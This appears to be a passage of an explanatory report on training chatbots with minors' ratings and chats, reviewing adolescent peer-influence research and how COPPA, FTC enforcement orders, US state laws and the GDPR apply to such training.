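Researchers later looked for the reason in the brain's response to reward. In *Peers increase adolescent risk taking*, Chein and colleagues (2011) used another driving game, the Stoplight task, in which players try to get through a series of junctions as fast as possible. Players lose time if they stop at a light and risk a crash if they drive through it. Adolescents, young adults and older adults played in a brain scanner, once alone and once while peers watched from the next room. Only the adolescents showed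 more activity in reward-related regions when their peers were watching.

#### Peers can also make adolescents careful

The effect depends heavily on who is present. According to the review *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, the effect disappeared when a slightly older adult joined the group, or when the player's mother or an unknown adult was there.

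Adolescents' risk taking also depends on what they think their peers want. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* argues that young drivers take more risks with friends in the car only when they believe those friends expect it. A randomised driving-simulator trial, *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers*, is consistent with this. Just after being left out by others, teenagers drove with a passenger who was secretly working for the researchers. They generally took more risks when the passenger seemed to approve of risky driving than when the passenger was passive.

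In *Explore with Me*, Lorenz and Kray (2022) found that being watched by peers made adolescents take fewer risks but explore more in the study's task. The drop in risk-taking is the reverse of the classic peer effect. Researchers have found that effect many times, so one contrary study doesn't overturn it, but it makes "adolescents prefer risk" too crude a summary to apply to a new setting.

#### Why a game does not predict a thumbs-up

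Even if peers reliably made adolescents take more risks in the Stoplight game, that would be weak evidence that adolescents upvote dangerous advice. Players take the risk themselves and immediately gain points or crash. A teenager takes no risk by rating an answer, and she may not intend to follow the advice. She is also usually alone, and adolescents and adults played the game most alike when they were alone. The researchers also measured what people did under time pressure, which can differ from what they would call good advice. For example, many teenagers who drive too fast would agree that a chatbot shouldn't recommend it.

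The game's link to real behaviour also needs testing. When Defoe and colleagues (2019) wrote *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?*, they knew of only one earlier study that had checked the Stoplight task against real-life risk-taking, and its participants were in late adolescence.

Even a simulated peer can produce the effect in older adolescents, according to the review of incentives, so a chatbot that talks like a friend might do the same. *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* reanalyses an experiment closer to the chatbot case, in which 157 people aged 10 to 26 chose between a gamble and a safe option 216 times. Before half of the choices, they saw what a virtual player, who usually gambled, had picked. People gambled more after seeing the player's choices, and the effect was largest in the youngest participants.

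This suggests that a model giving reckless advice would sway younger users more than older ones, which is a strong reason to keep such advice out of a general model. It does not show whether minors would rate such advice highly. Only an experiment in which minors and adults judge cautious and reckless answers to the same question could settle that.

#### Thirteen, seventeen and nineteen

In the gambling experiment, the virtual player's influence declined steadily with age, without a sudden drop at 18. A 17-year-old may therefore differ less from a first-year student than from a 13-year-old. Gardner and Steinberg also found a clear peer effect among 18- to 22-year-olds.

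If the case for excluding minors' ratings rests on this research, it also applies, less strongly, to young adults. They write a large share of ChatGPT's messages, and removing only users under 18 would leave all of those messages in the data. The psychological research doesn't establish 18 as the cutoff, though there may be good legal and ethical reasons to choose it.

Chatbot studies provide even less evidence about age differences within adolescence. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study were aged 11 to 15. The older ones trusted the relational chatbot slightly less, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. They also liked the transparent chatbot slightly less, so they may just have been harder to please. Age did not significantly affect which chatbot participants chose. Applying these results to 17-year-olds would be a guess, and a company that wants to treat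 younger and older teenagers differently would need its own data on both.

### From a preference to a rating

A real difference in taste might still never reach the training data, because people don't record most of what they think of an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that even the judgments annotators do give often reflect no genuine preference. The paper is about people whose task is to compare answers, and a teenager who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down while leaving the app has less reason to think about the rating than they do.

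Missing ratings are a particular problem when users put up with unsatisfactory answers, and the Chinese students were very tolerant of them. If a student thinks a chatbot is too compliant but carries on without giving a thumbs-down, the company sees only the praise from students who liked the answer. The ratings could then make teenagers look fonder of flattery than they are. The student who would trust the chatbot's answer over his own in an exam raises a different problem, because he can't mark down a wrong answer that he believes.

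Minors' ratings could also push a model towards risk even if minors like risk no more than adults do. Users of all ages rarely reward refusals, and teenagers probably get more of them because of the extra limits in ChatGPT for Teens. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of adults' requests and 6% of teenagers', and both groups dislike refusals equally. Unrewarded refusals would then be about three times as common in the teenagers' data, which would strengthen the bias against refusing. These figures are invented, but a company could get real ones by counting refusals in each age group.

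### Whether a difference survives training

In studies of adult raters, age affected some judgments but not others. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a collection of 107,620 online comments for which age was among the rater traits that most clearly affected toxicity ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found no effect of age on toxicity ratings when 1,095 adults in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts about gender. Age affected only helpfulness ratings, which were lower among people in their fifties than among those aged 18 to 30.

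Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on ratings from different groups and compared the results, which is the kind of test needed to support the claim about minors. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The pattern held across seven models. Differences between groups' ratings can therefore carry over into the trained models, but the team did not train separate models by age because age had not affected ratings of the two qualities it was studying.

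Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet training on conservatives' ratings produced the less emotionally aware model. Similarly, men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, but training on men's ratings produced the more toxic model. This is probably because a model learns a stricter standard from stricter ratings. If teenagers gave a chatbot higher ratings than adults do, we would still need to know which answers they marked down to predict what a model would learn from them.

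The same study also suggests that not every difference between groups is a fault to remove. When raters disagreed, training on all their ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. The raters were adults and the subject was narrow, but the minority's judgments evidently contained useful information. Minors may likewise notice problems that adults miss, such as advice about school that no pupil could follow.

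These experiments also show a larger effect than a company should expect from minors' ratings, because each model learned from one group alone. A general model would learn from minors' ratings mixed with adults' ratings and other rewards, so a difference of a few points could almost disappear, unless the model learned to recognise teenagers and answer them differently.

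## Applying COPPA and other United States law

A company needs the legal right to use minors' ratings, and in the United States that right depends heavily on whether the user is under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, gives parents control over most of the data that online services collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the act through a rule. The latest amendments to the rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

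The girl who quarrelled with her friend is 15, so COPPA doesn't protect her. Suppose her 11-year-old brother uses the same chatbot, asks about a quarrel of his own and gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up. The company can decide whether it may train on his chat by answering five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user under 13? | Go on | COPPA does not apply |
| Is the service directed to children, or does the company know that this user is a child? | Go on | COPPA does not apply |
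| Is the data personal information? | Go on | COPPA does not restrict its use |
| Did a parent give verifiable consent? | Go on | The company may not collect or use the data, with narrow exceptions |
| Does the consent cover training? | The company may train, within limits on how long it keeps the data | The company must ask the parent again |

### Which services and users COPPA covers

eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, the government's continuously updated text, lists the evidence that a service is directed to children. It includes the subject matter, animated characters, music, language and advertising. The 2025 amendments added marketing plans, reviews and the ages of people who use similar services.

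A general chatbot that bars children under 13 is probably not directed to them, even if many use it. In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC (2025) says it weighs all the circumstances together, and it declined to exempt services able to show that only a small percentage of their users are under 13. By the same reasoning, the survey finding that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion could count as evidence that a chatbot is directed to children, but wouldn't decide the question.

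Some services are directed to children, but not as their main audience. These "mixed audience" services may ask users their age and apply COPPA only to those under 13. They must ask neutrally, without a preselected age or any encouragement to lie.

COPPA applies to most general chatbots only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. If the brother enters a birth date that makes him 14 and nothing else reveals his age, the company has no duty to investigate. If his mother then writes to say he is 11, the company has actual knowledge. The rule covers a company that knows it is "collecting or maintaining" a child's information, so the company would find it hard to defend keeping his old chats for training after her message.

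Age prediction and human review make actual knowledge harder to judge. OpenAI's age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, so the company can't learn from it that a user is under 13. But a person reviewing chats to improve a model may read one where the user mentions being in fifth grade. The rule doesn't define actual knowledge, so it is unclear when a reviewer's knowledge counts as the company's. A company whose staff read chats should at least give them a way to report a child's account.

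Children under 13 can use Gemini with a parent's permission through Family Link. Google knows these users are children, so COPPA applies to their chats and feedback.

A general model can also reach children through another company's product, such as a talking toy. The toy maker is responsible if it benefits from letting the model's developer collect data from its users. The developer is also responsible if it knows it is collecting data directly from users of a child-directed product. Disney recently paid $10 million over data collected through another company's service, YouTube. According to the National Law Review, the complaint alleged that Disney failed to label some of its videos as made for kids, which allowed the collection of young viewers' data for targeted advertising.

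### Whether chats and ratings are personal information

Personal information includes names, email addresses, recordings of a child's voice and persistent identifiers, such as a customer number stored in a cookie. It also includes any information about the child or the parents that a company collects online from the child and combines with one of these identifiers. The brother's chat about his quarrel counts as personal information if the company stores it under his account. His thumbs-up probably does too, because it records his opinion and is linked to the same account.

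Under COPPA, a company needs a parent's consent for both an 11-year-old's chat and his rating, so the law gives it no reason to treat them differently. COPPA does not address whether the child's taste should help decide what counts as a good answer.

The rule also covers implicit signals, since its definition of collection includes passive tracking. A company doesn't need consent if it collects only a persistent identifier and uses it solely to support internal operations, such as analysing how the service works. But a chatbot that stores the brother's conversation collects much more than an identifier, so this exception probably wouldn't cover a record of his return the next evening.

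Another exception lets a company process a child's spoken question without consent. The company may use the recording only to respond to the request and must delete it immediately afterwards. If it kept the recording to train a speech model, it would lose the exception.

Removing the account number from a chat doesn't make up for missing consent. A fully anonymised chat may no longer be personal information, but the company needed consent before it collected the chat. Anonymising text is also difficult when an 11-year-old has typed his own name, his friend's name and the name of their school.

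### What a parent has to agree to

Consent is verifiable if the company uses a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Under the rule, companies can use a signed form, a card transaction, a video call with trained staff or one of several kinds of identity check. A training setting that is on by default does not meet this standard, even if a parent could have found it and turned it off.

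The company must tell the parent what data it will collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it. It must also ask for consent again before making a material change to these practices. If the mother agreed to a homework chatbot whose notice did not mention training, the company would almost certainly need new consent before training on her son's chats.

#### Training a company's own model

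In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC treats giving children's data to third parties to train AI as not "integral" to a service. A company that wants to do this needs separate parental consent, in addition to consent for collecting and using the data. The passage concerns disclosure to others, so it doesn't require separate consent when a company trains its own model.

The rule's text does not mention AI. Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise attributes the point to the commentary. The passage strongly indicates how the FTC would enforce the rule, but a court could interpret the rule differently.

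| | Company trains its own model | Company gives data to another company for training |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent | Can be part of the consent to collect and use data | Must be separate |
| Notice to the parent | How the company will use the data | Also who will receive it, by name or category, and why |
| Consent by email or text message | Allowed with an extra confirmation step, if the company discloses no children's data | Not allowed |
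| If the parent refuses | The company may be able to end the child's access | The company may not make access depend on consent |

A parent who objects to training has less protection when the company is training its own model. She can at any time refuse further use of her child's data and have it deleted, but the company may then be allowed to end the child's access. The COPPA rule, however, bars companies from making a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. The FTC has applied this ban to data collected for targeted advertising and might also apply it to training. But a child has to type a question to get an answer, so the company could argue that training requires no additional disclosure.

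The rule is harder to apply when a company sends portions of chats to other firms for labeling, as OpenAI may do. A contractor is not a third party under the rule if it only supports the service's internal operations. These include maintaining or analysing the service, personalising content and protecting security, but the rule does not list developing new models. If labeling for training falls outside the list, sending the brother's chat to outside annotators is a disclosure that needs separate consent. A cautious company would ask for that consent or have its own staff do the labeling.

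#### How long the company may keep the data

The COPPA rule forbids keeping children's personal information indefinitely, but it sets no maximum number of years. Each company must publish a written policy giving its purposes for collecting the data, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deletion.

An earlier draft would have barred companies from keeping data for a "secondary purpose". An advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count as one. The FTC replied that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses each one along with the business need and the timeframe. The agency then dropped the phrase because it had caused confusion.

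A company may keep children's chats to train its own model if the parent has consented and the policy covers that use. It can't keep them for as long as it has models to improve, because that would be indefinite. Google's three-year limit on reviewed Gemini feedback is a fixed period, but Google would need a business reason to keep a nine-year-old's feedback that long.

A parent may also be unable to use the right to have the data deleted if the company has already separated the child's rated chats from the child's account.

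#### Training for engagement

The FTC also proposed limits on how companies could use children's data to keep them online. When encouraging children to use a service, companies would have been barred from relying on two exceptions to parental consent: the one for persistent identifiers and the one for using contact details to respond more than once to a child's request. The proposal would not have created a separate parental consent for maximising engagement.

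The FTC dropped both restrictions. Commenters had objected that the wording would also restrict useful prompts, such as homework reminders, and might violate free speech rights. Under the final rule, a company with a parent's consent may train on signals such as return visits if its notice covers that use. The FTC warned that it could still use section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, against companies that prolong children's use and increase the risk of harm.

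### Cases about models trained on children's data

#### Amazon Alexa

On 31 May 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations*. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, it allegedly failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases.

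Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve speech recognition. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings could have helped Alexa understand them better. The FTC saw this benefit as evidence of how much Amazon had gained from data it should have deleted. A company could face the same objection if it keeps children's chats too long and argues that it needs them to serve children well.

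Amazon settled for $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required it to identify child profiles inactive for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child returned. The order also bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. But Amazon may keep using data products built before the deletion, so it did not have to discard Alexa models already trained on the children's voices.

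The case covered more than recordings. In the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, a federal prosecutor listed the questions a child asks Alexa among the data parents should control. Those questions are the closest equivalent to the brother's chat.

#### WW and Kurbo

An earlier case, from 2022, led to a smaller penalty but a harsher order. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-management app to children as young as eight. According to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, and the FTC's chair said they had illegally collected children's sensitive health information.

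WSGR Data Advisor explains that the companies had to delete the data they had already collected unless they obtained parents' consent within 30 days. They also had to destroy every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from the app, the first time a COPPA case had required this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that from then on they had to delete a child's data within a year of the last use of the app.

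The FTC obtained a similar order against Amazon's home-security company, Ring, on the day of the Alexa settlement. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (2023) reports that Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed.

Alexa may have been treated differently because its case was mainly about keeping data too long, while Kurbo and Ring allegedly lacked permission to use the data. A few settlements don't establish a rule, but they suggest that missing consent puts a model at greater risk than late deletion does.

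### Whether an order could reach a chat model

Suppose a company trains a reward model on a million ratings, including 2,000 from children it knew were under 13 and whose parents never consented. If the FTC obtained an order worded like Kurbo's, the company would have to destroy the reward model because it was developed partly with children's data. The wording sets no minimum share, so the order would apply even though the children supplied only 0.2% of the ratings.

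The chat model's position is less certain. If its training never used the children's chats as prompts or examples, their data affected it only through the reward model's scores. The FTC could argue that the company still developed the chat model "in part" with that data, since the children's ratings helped determine the scores. The company could answer that this reading has no clear limit, because it would also cover a second model trained on the first one's answers, and perhaps a third trained on the second's.

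The company's argument would be much weaker if it had used direct preference optimisation, because the chat model would then have been trained directly on the children's choices. The same would be true if it had used the children's questions as prompts, even if it had discarded their ratings and had adults judge the answers.

The Alexa order defines its terms more broadly, with "data product" covering both predictions made from children's data and services improved by that data. A reward model's scores are arguably such predictions and, if so, the definition would also cover the chat model they helped to train. But the order only restricts future use of deleted data and does not apply to existing products. An order that combined its definition with the Kurbo order's requirement to destroy models would clearly threaten the chat model.

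The order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, a case against an education platform, defines affected models more narrowly, as those developed with children's data that the company collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. Under that wording, a company with good consent records could show that some of its models were unaffected.

If a company used children's ratings only to choose which of two finished versions to release, it would be harder to argue that the company had used their data to develop the one it released. The company would still have needed consent to collect and use the ratings.

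All these orders came from settlements, so they show what companies agreed to, not how far a court would go. None of them concerned a general chat model with hundreds of millions of users. The FTC might hesitate to demand that a company destroy such a model over a small amount of data, or a court might refuse to order it. A company can reduce its potential loss by saving a copy of the chat model before preference training. If no children's data went into that copy, the company could repeat preference training with a new reward model instead of starting again.

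### Ages 13 to 17

As of 13 August 2026, COPPA's consent rules apply only to children under 13, so under federal law a company doesn't need a parent's permission to train on a 15-year-old's chat. COPPA 2.0, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would extend the act's protections to teenagers under 17.

Section 5 of the FTC Act has no age limit, and it covers deceptive promises by companies. The Alexa case included charges under this act that Amazon had misled users about deleting their data. If OpenAI trained on a teenager's rated chat after a parent had opted out, the FTC could argue that OpenAI's opt-out promise to parents was deceptive.

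In September 2025, the FTC began a study of chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protect minors, profit from engagement and use personal information from conversations. Such a study can lead to enforcement or new policy, but it doesn't itself restrict training.

State law can offer teenagers more protection. California's general privacy law requires companies to get permission before selling the personal information of someone they know is under 16, and teenagers aged 13 to 15 can give that permission themselves. A chatbot company would therefore need the girl's permission to sell her conversation to another developer. The requirement doesn't apply when the company trains its own model. Once she turned 16, she would have to opt out to prevent sales, as adults do.

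California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates how the chatbots behave. For example, operators must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These duties affect what a company should train its model to do, but they don't determine whose chats it may use for training. State design codes may add other duties.

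New York's Child Data Protection Act applies more directly to training. Since 20 June 2025, companies have needed informed consent to process the data of a user they know is 13 to 17, unless the processing is strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the act. Those purposes include providing the service the user asked for and running the company's internal operations. But the act excludes research and development from internal operations, so a company would struggle to justify training a new model on that basis. The company could argue that training is necessary to provide the chatbot, but the chatbot can answer the girl's question without being trained on it.

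A training switch that is on by default would not count as consent under the New York act. The company must ask separately, explain that the user can refuse and still use the service, and make refusal the most prominent option. The teenager makes this choice, not the parent. In OpenAI's controls for linked accounts, however, training is on by default and only the parent can turn it off. In New York, OpenAI would need the girl's own consent before training on her chat or thumbs-up, unless it has another legal ground or treats accounts there differently.

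## Applying the GDPR

In the European Economic Area, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects both the 15-year-old and her 11-year-old brother. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. The regulation offers six, including the person's consent, a contract with that person and the company's legitimate interests. The basis a company chooses largely determines whether a parent has a say in training. The United Kingdom has its own, very similar version of the GDPR, under which children can consent to online services from age 13. A separate Children's Code sets design duties.

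### When the age of consent matters

Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent for an online service that it offers directly to a child. It is often misread as a ban on using the data of anyone under 16 without a parent's permission. Where it applies, children can consent alone from 16, or from a lower age set by their country, which can be no lower than 13. France chose 15 and Italy 14, while Germany and Ireland kept 16. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did.

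According to its Gemini notice, Google's legal basis for answering a question is its contract with the user, and its basis for using typed chats to improve its models is legitimate interests. It relies on consent only for a few features and for using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services. Article 8 would therefore matter if Google wanted to train on a recording of the girl asking her question, but not if she had typed it.

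OpenAI requires European users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but this requirement doesn't come from Article 8 either, because no country can set the age for parental consent above 16. A parent's permission to use a service is also not consent to training.

### The legitimate-interests test

The fullest guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The opinion guides those regulators but does not decide any company's case. A company must show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own. It should document its reasoning before it starts.

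#### The interest

The first step is the easiest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB says that developing a conversational agent to assist users could qualify. An interest stated as "improving our products" would be too vague to help much with the later steps. A more specific one, such as "giving teenagers more useful answers about friendship", would make it possible to ask whether the girl's chat serves that purpose.

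The requirement of lawfulness could rule out some uses of minors' data. Among the laws that could make an interest unlawful, the EDPB lists the ban on manipulative practices in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Using minors' return visits to train a model to be harder to stop using would invite that objection, but ordinary training on thumbs-up ratings would not.

#### Necessity

Necessity is harder to show, because a company must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. It could use adults' ratings, or pay annotators to judge answers to made-up questions of the kind teenagers ask. It could also recruit a panel of teenagers who agree to take part with their parents' permission.

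The EDPB points to two standards for how good the alternative must be. It refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but it also cites an adviser to the EU's highest court, who argued in a 2008 case about a government register that an alternative need only perform adequately. Paid annotators clearly meet the lower standard, since OpenAI's 2022 method relied on them. They may not meet the higher one if the purpose is to learn what a 15-year-old finds clear or condescending.

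A company's case for using minors' data therefore depends partly on how it defines its purpose. If it wants a generally better model, it will struggle to explain why millions of adults' ratings are not enough. Adults' ratings may be a poor substitute if it wants to serve teenagers better, but it would still have to show why the panel of volunteers would not suffice, for example because a panel could not cover enough subjects or languages.

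The company's own measurements could also count against it. If leaving out minors' ratings hardly changes the reward model's scores, the company can't easily call those ratings necessary. If the scores change a lot, the ratings may well be necessary, but they also have a large effect on the model's answers to all users, which the company must then justify in the third step.

A company that passes this step should still use as little data as it can. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, suggest synthetic data, filters that exclude certain categories of data, and pseudonymisation. The guidelines cover only scraped data, but all three measures would also work for chats.

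#### The balance

Under the test in Article 6(1)(f), a person's interests may override the company's, "in particular where the data subject is a child". This gives children's interests extra weight without banning the use of their data. The EDPB likewise lists being a child among the factors that affect how serious the risks are, along with the amount of data, how private it is and the person's relationship with the company.

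Some facts about the girl's chat favour the company. She gave it the data directly, so it can easily tell her what it does with her chats. She may benefit if the model improves, and her thumbs-up suggests that she expected someone to take note of her opinion. But she is 15, the chat is about a painful quarrel, and she may not realise that one tap can hand over the entire conversation. Her friend is probably also a minor and never agreed to any of this.

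What a minor could reasonably expect to happen to their data is central to the GDPR's balancing test. The EDPB says that mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that users could reasonably expect it. It also suggests that regulators consider whether a company uses people's data only to tailor their own service or to change the service for all customers. Preference training of a general model changes it for all customers.

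The EU's highest court has considered a related use, product improvement. In its 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it accepted that this could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' rights, "particularly in the case where that user is a child". Meta's processing was very extensive and included data about users' activity outside Facebook, which they could not reasonably expect. A company that takes a single rated chat, after a clear warning, has a better case than Meta had.

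Safeguards can shift the balance only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing names with false ones, waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. An opt-out is conditional if it stops applying when the user taps thumbs-up. A teenager who has turned training off also has good reason to expect that the company will not train on her chats, even the ones she rates.

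On these facts, a company would probably fail the test if it collected every minor's rated chats by default to improve its model in general. It could plausibly pass if it collected a limited number to serve teenagers better, removed names and intimate material, explained the use beside the rating button and honoured every opt-out. No regulator appears to have ruled on either practice.

#### Chats and ratings under the test

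The test can produce a different ranking of the options than concern about flattery would. If the company discards the girl's rating and sends her question to annotators, her taste stays out of the reward model, but more people see her quarrel than if the rated chat were processed automatically. Counting each model version's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without keeping the conversations is much less intrusive, but it still lets minors' ratings influence which version the company releases.

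The effect on the model is still relevant to the balance. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the people who will use a model as well as those whose data trained it, and gives the example of a model that harms vulnerable people's mental health by recommending inappropriate content. A regulator could therefore ask for evidence that training on minors' ratings does not make the model more flattering to minors.

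### The same case under consent

If the company asked for consent instead, it could not leave the training setting on and wait for objections. Consent has to be a free, specific and informed choice made by a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count.

| | Legitimate interests | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides for a 15-year-old | The company, after the three-step test | The girl in France or Italy, a parent in Germany or Ireland |
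| Training by default | Possible if the company passes the test | Not allowed |
| What the company must be able to show | Its reasoning on all three steps | Valid consent and, where needed, reasonable checks on the parent |
| If she changes her mind | She can object, but the company may have grounds to refuse | She can withdraw, and the company must stop |
| Sensitive data, such as health | Not enough alone | Enough only if the consent is explicit |

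A thumbs-up is a clear action, but it expresses an opinion on an answer, not agreement to training. After the tap, the company could ask, "May we keep this chat and use it to train our AI?" It could also ask about the conversation and the rating separately, so that a teenager could donate a useful question without her rating being treated as correct. She should keep access to the chatbot if she says no.

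Consent has drawbacks too. Most teenagers might ignore the request, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. In Germany or Ireland, the company would have to contact a parent and collect data about that parent. Unless the company also asked the girl, a parent could agree to training on a conversation she would rather have kept private.

Even so, consent is easier to defend for the girl's rated chat, because the company would not have to prove that its interests outweigh a child's, and the girl or her parent would make a real choice. The company would still have to limit the data to what the purpose requires, whichever legal basis it used. The EDPB notes that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, so a company that can pass the legitimate-interests test does not have to ask for consent.

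### Explaining training to a teenager

Information meant for a child must be in language that the child can easily understand. A sentence beside the thumb icon would inform the girl better than a long privacy notice: "If you tap this, we keep the whole chat, people may read it, and we may use it to train our AI." Gemini's version would also have to mention the last 24 hours of chats. The company should show the sentence before she taps, so that she can decide not to.

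A company must also state its purposes when it collects the data. The girl wrote to get advice, and training a model is a separate purpose. If the company adds that purpose later without asking for consent, it has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, the setting in which she wrote, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for her and any safeguards. As Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* points out, Opinion 28/2024 does not cover compatibility, so it offers little help to a company that wants to train on old chats.

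Safety work should be assessed separately from preference training. Google lists updating safety classifiers under protecting people from harm, separately from improving its services. A company might be able to justify training a classifier on a minor's chat about self-harm even if it could not justify using the same chat in preference training.

#### Keeping a record of age

To exclude minors, a company has to know which users are minors, and a user's age is also personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms not to store users' estimated ages or age ranges permanently if their only legal ground for doing so is the duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act may not cover every chatbot as a platform, but the concern about storing ages applies to any company that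 estimates them.

This does not rule out the age label a company needs to find minors' ratings later. The company could attach a simple "under 18" mark to each chat, use it only to exclude minors' data and answer requests about that data, and delete it along with the chat. It would need to justify the mark as a separate use of data. Keeping a permanent profile of each user's estimated age would be much harder to justify.

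### Sensitive data and other people's messages

Article 9 forbids most processing of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and a few other subjects. It has no exception for legitimate interests. A company that wants to train on such data from private chats would usually need explicit consent. Teenagers who ask a chatbot about depression or whether they might be gay are providing this kind of data, and a company can't avoid the rule by promising not to look for it.

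The girl's quarrel may contain nothing sensitive, but feedback to Gemini could also include that morning's question about a rash. In the *Meta* judgment, the court held that the ban on processing sensitive data can cover a whole set of data if at least one item is sensitive and the company collects the items together and cannot separate them. A filter that catches the word "depression" but misses "I can't get out of bed any more" would leave sensitive data in the set, so the ban could still cover all of it.

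Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach, such as emails and direct messages, but have now promised not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion and contrary to the GDPR. Several companies have also committed not to train on sensitive data, and talks on this continue.

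The statement does not mention minors, and it concerns accounts that people connect to an agent, not what they type into a chatbot. But if the girl pastes in her friend's messages to ask what they mean, the chat contains the same kind of material. The friend doesn't know about it and can't opt out. A cautious company would exclude pasted conversations from training whatever the user's age.

### Objection and erasure

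When a company relies on legitimate interests, the girl has a right to object under Article 21. She must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. "I was 15 and it was about a friend" is such a reason, and a company would find it hard to show compelling grounds for using one more training example. Google accepts objections through a form in its help centre or the option below an answer to report a legal issue.

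The right to object belongs to the girl, not to her parents. If a parent alone controls the training setting, as in OpenAI's linked accounts, the company still needs to give the teenager a way to object. A parent can often act for a young child, but that doesn't take the right away from a 15-year-old who can use it herself.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when they withdraw consent, when they successfully object to the processing, when the processing was unlawful, and when a company collected the data while offering an online service to a child. According to the regulation's preamble, people can still use this right after they grow up, so a 25-year-old could ask a company to erase the chats she wrote at 15.

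The ground for erasing data collected in childhood refers to Article 8, so a company could argue that it covers only data collected with consent. The user could still object to the processing and request erasure on the basis of that objection. The EDPB suggests that companies avoid such disputes by erasing data on request even when no legal ground for erasure applies, and it counts this as a safeguard in the balancing test.

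These rights are hard to use once a company has separated a chat from the account. Under the GDPR, a company that can't tell which data is a particular person's may decline to erase it unless that person supplies information that helps to find it. A distinctive sentence from the chat might be enough, but few people could quote one ten years later. A company could reduce the problem by waiting before it separates a minor's chats and telling the minor how long they have left to use these rights.

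Deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already used it. Whether the model is then a legal problem depends on what it retains and whether the training was lawful.

### A model trained on unlawful data

According to the EDPB, a regulator that found a company had no legal basis for training on thousands of minors' rated chats could fine the company, restrict its use of the data for a time or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that was not enough, the regulator could order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. The measure must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider the risks to the people concerned, how serious the breach was, how much data it involved and whether the company can retrain the model.

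This differs from the American orders that required companies to destroy every model they had built even partly with children's data. If minors supplied 0.2% of the ratings behind a reward model, a European regulator would have reason to prefer erasing those ratings and retraining the reward model. The regulator could go further if the breach was deliberate or the company could not identify the minors' data.

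The EDPB also considers what happens when the model goes into use, and distinguishes three situations.

| Who uses the model | Does it retain personal data? | Effect of the earlier breach |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Yes | The breach counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interests to run the model |
| Another company | Yes | That company should have checked how the developer trained the model |
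| Either | No | The breach should not make it unlawful to run the model |

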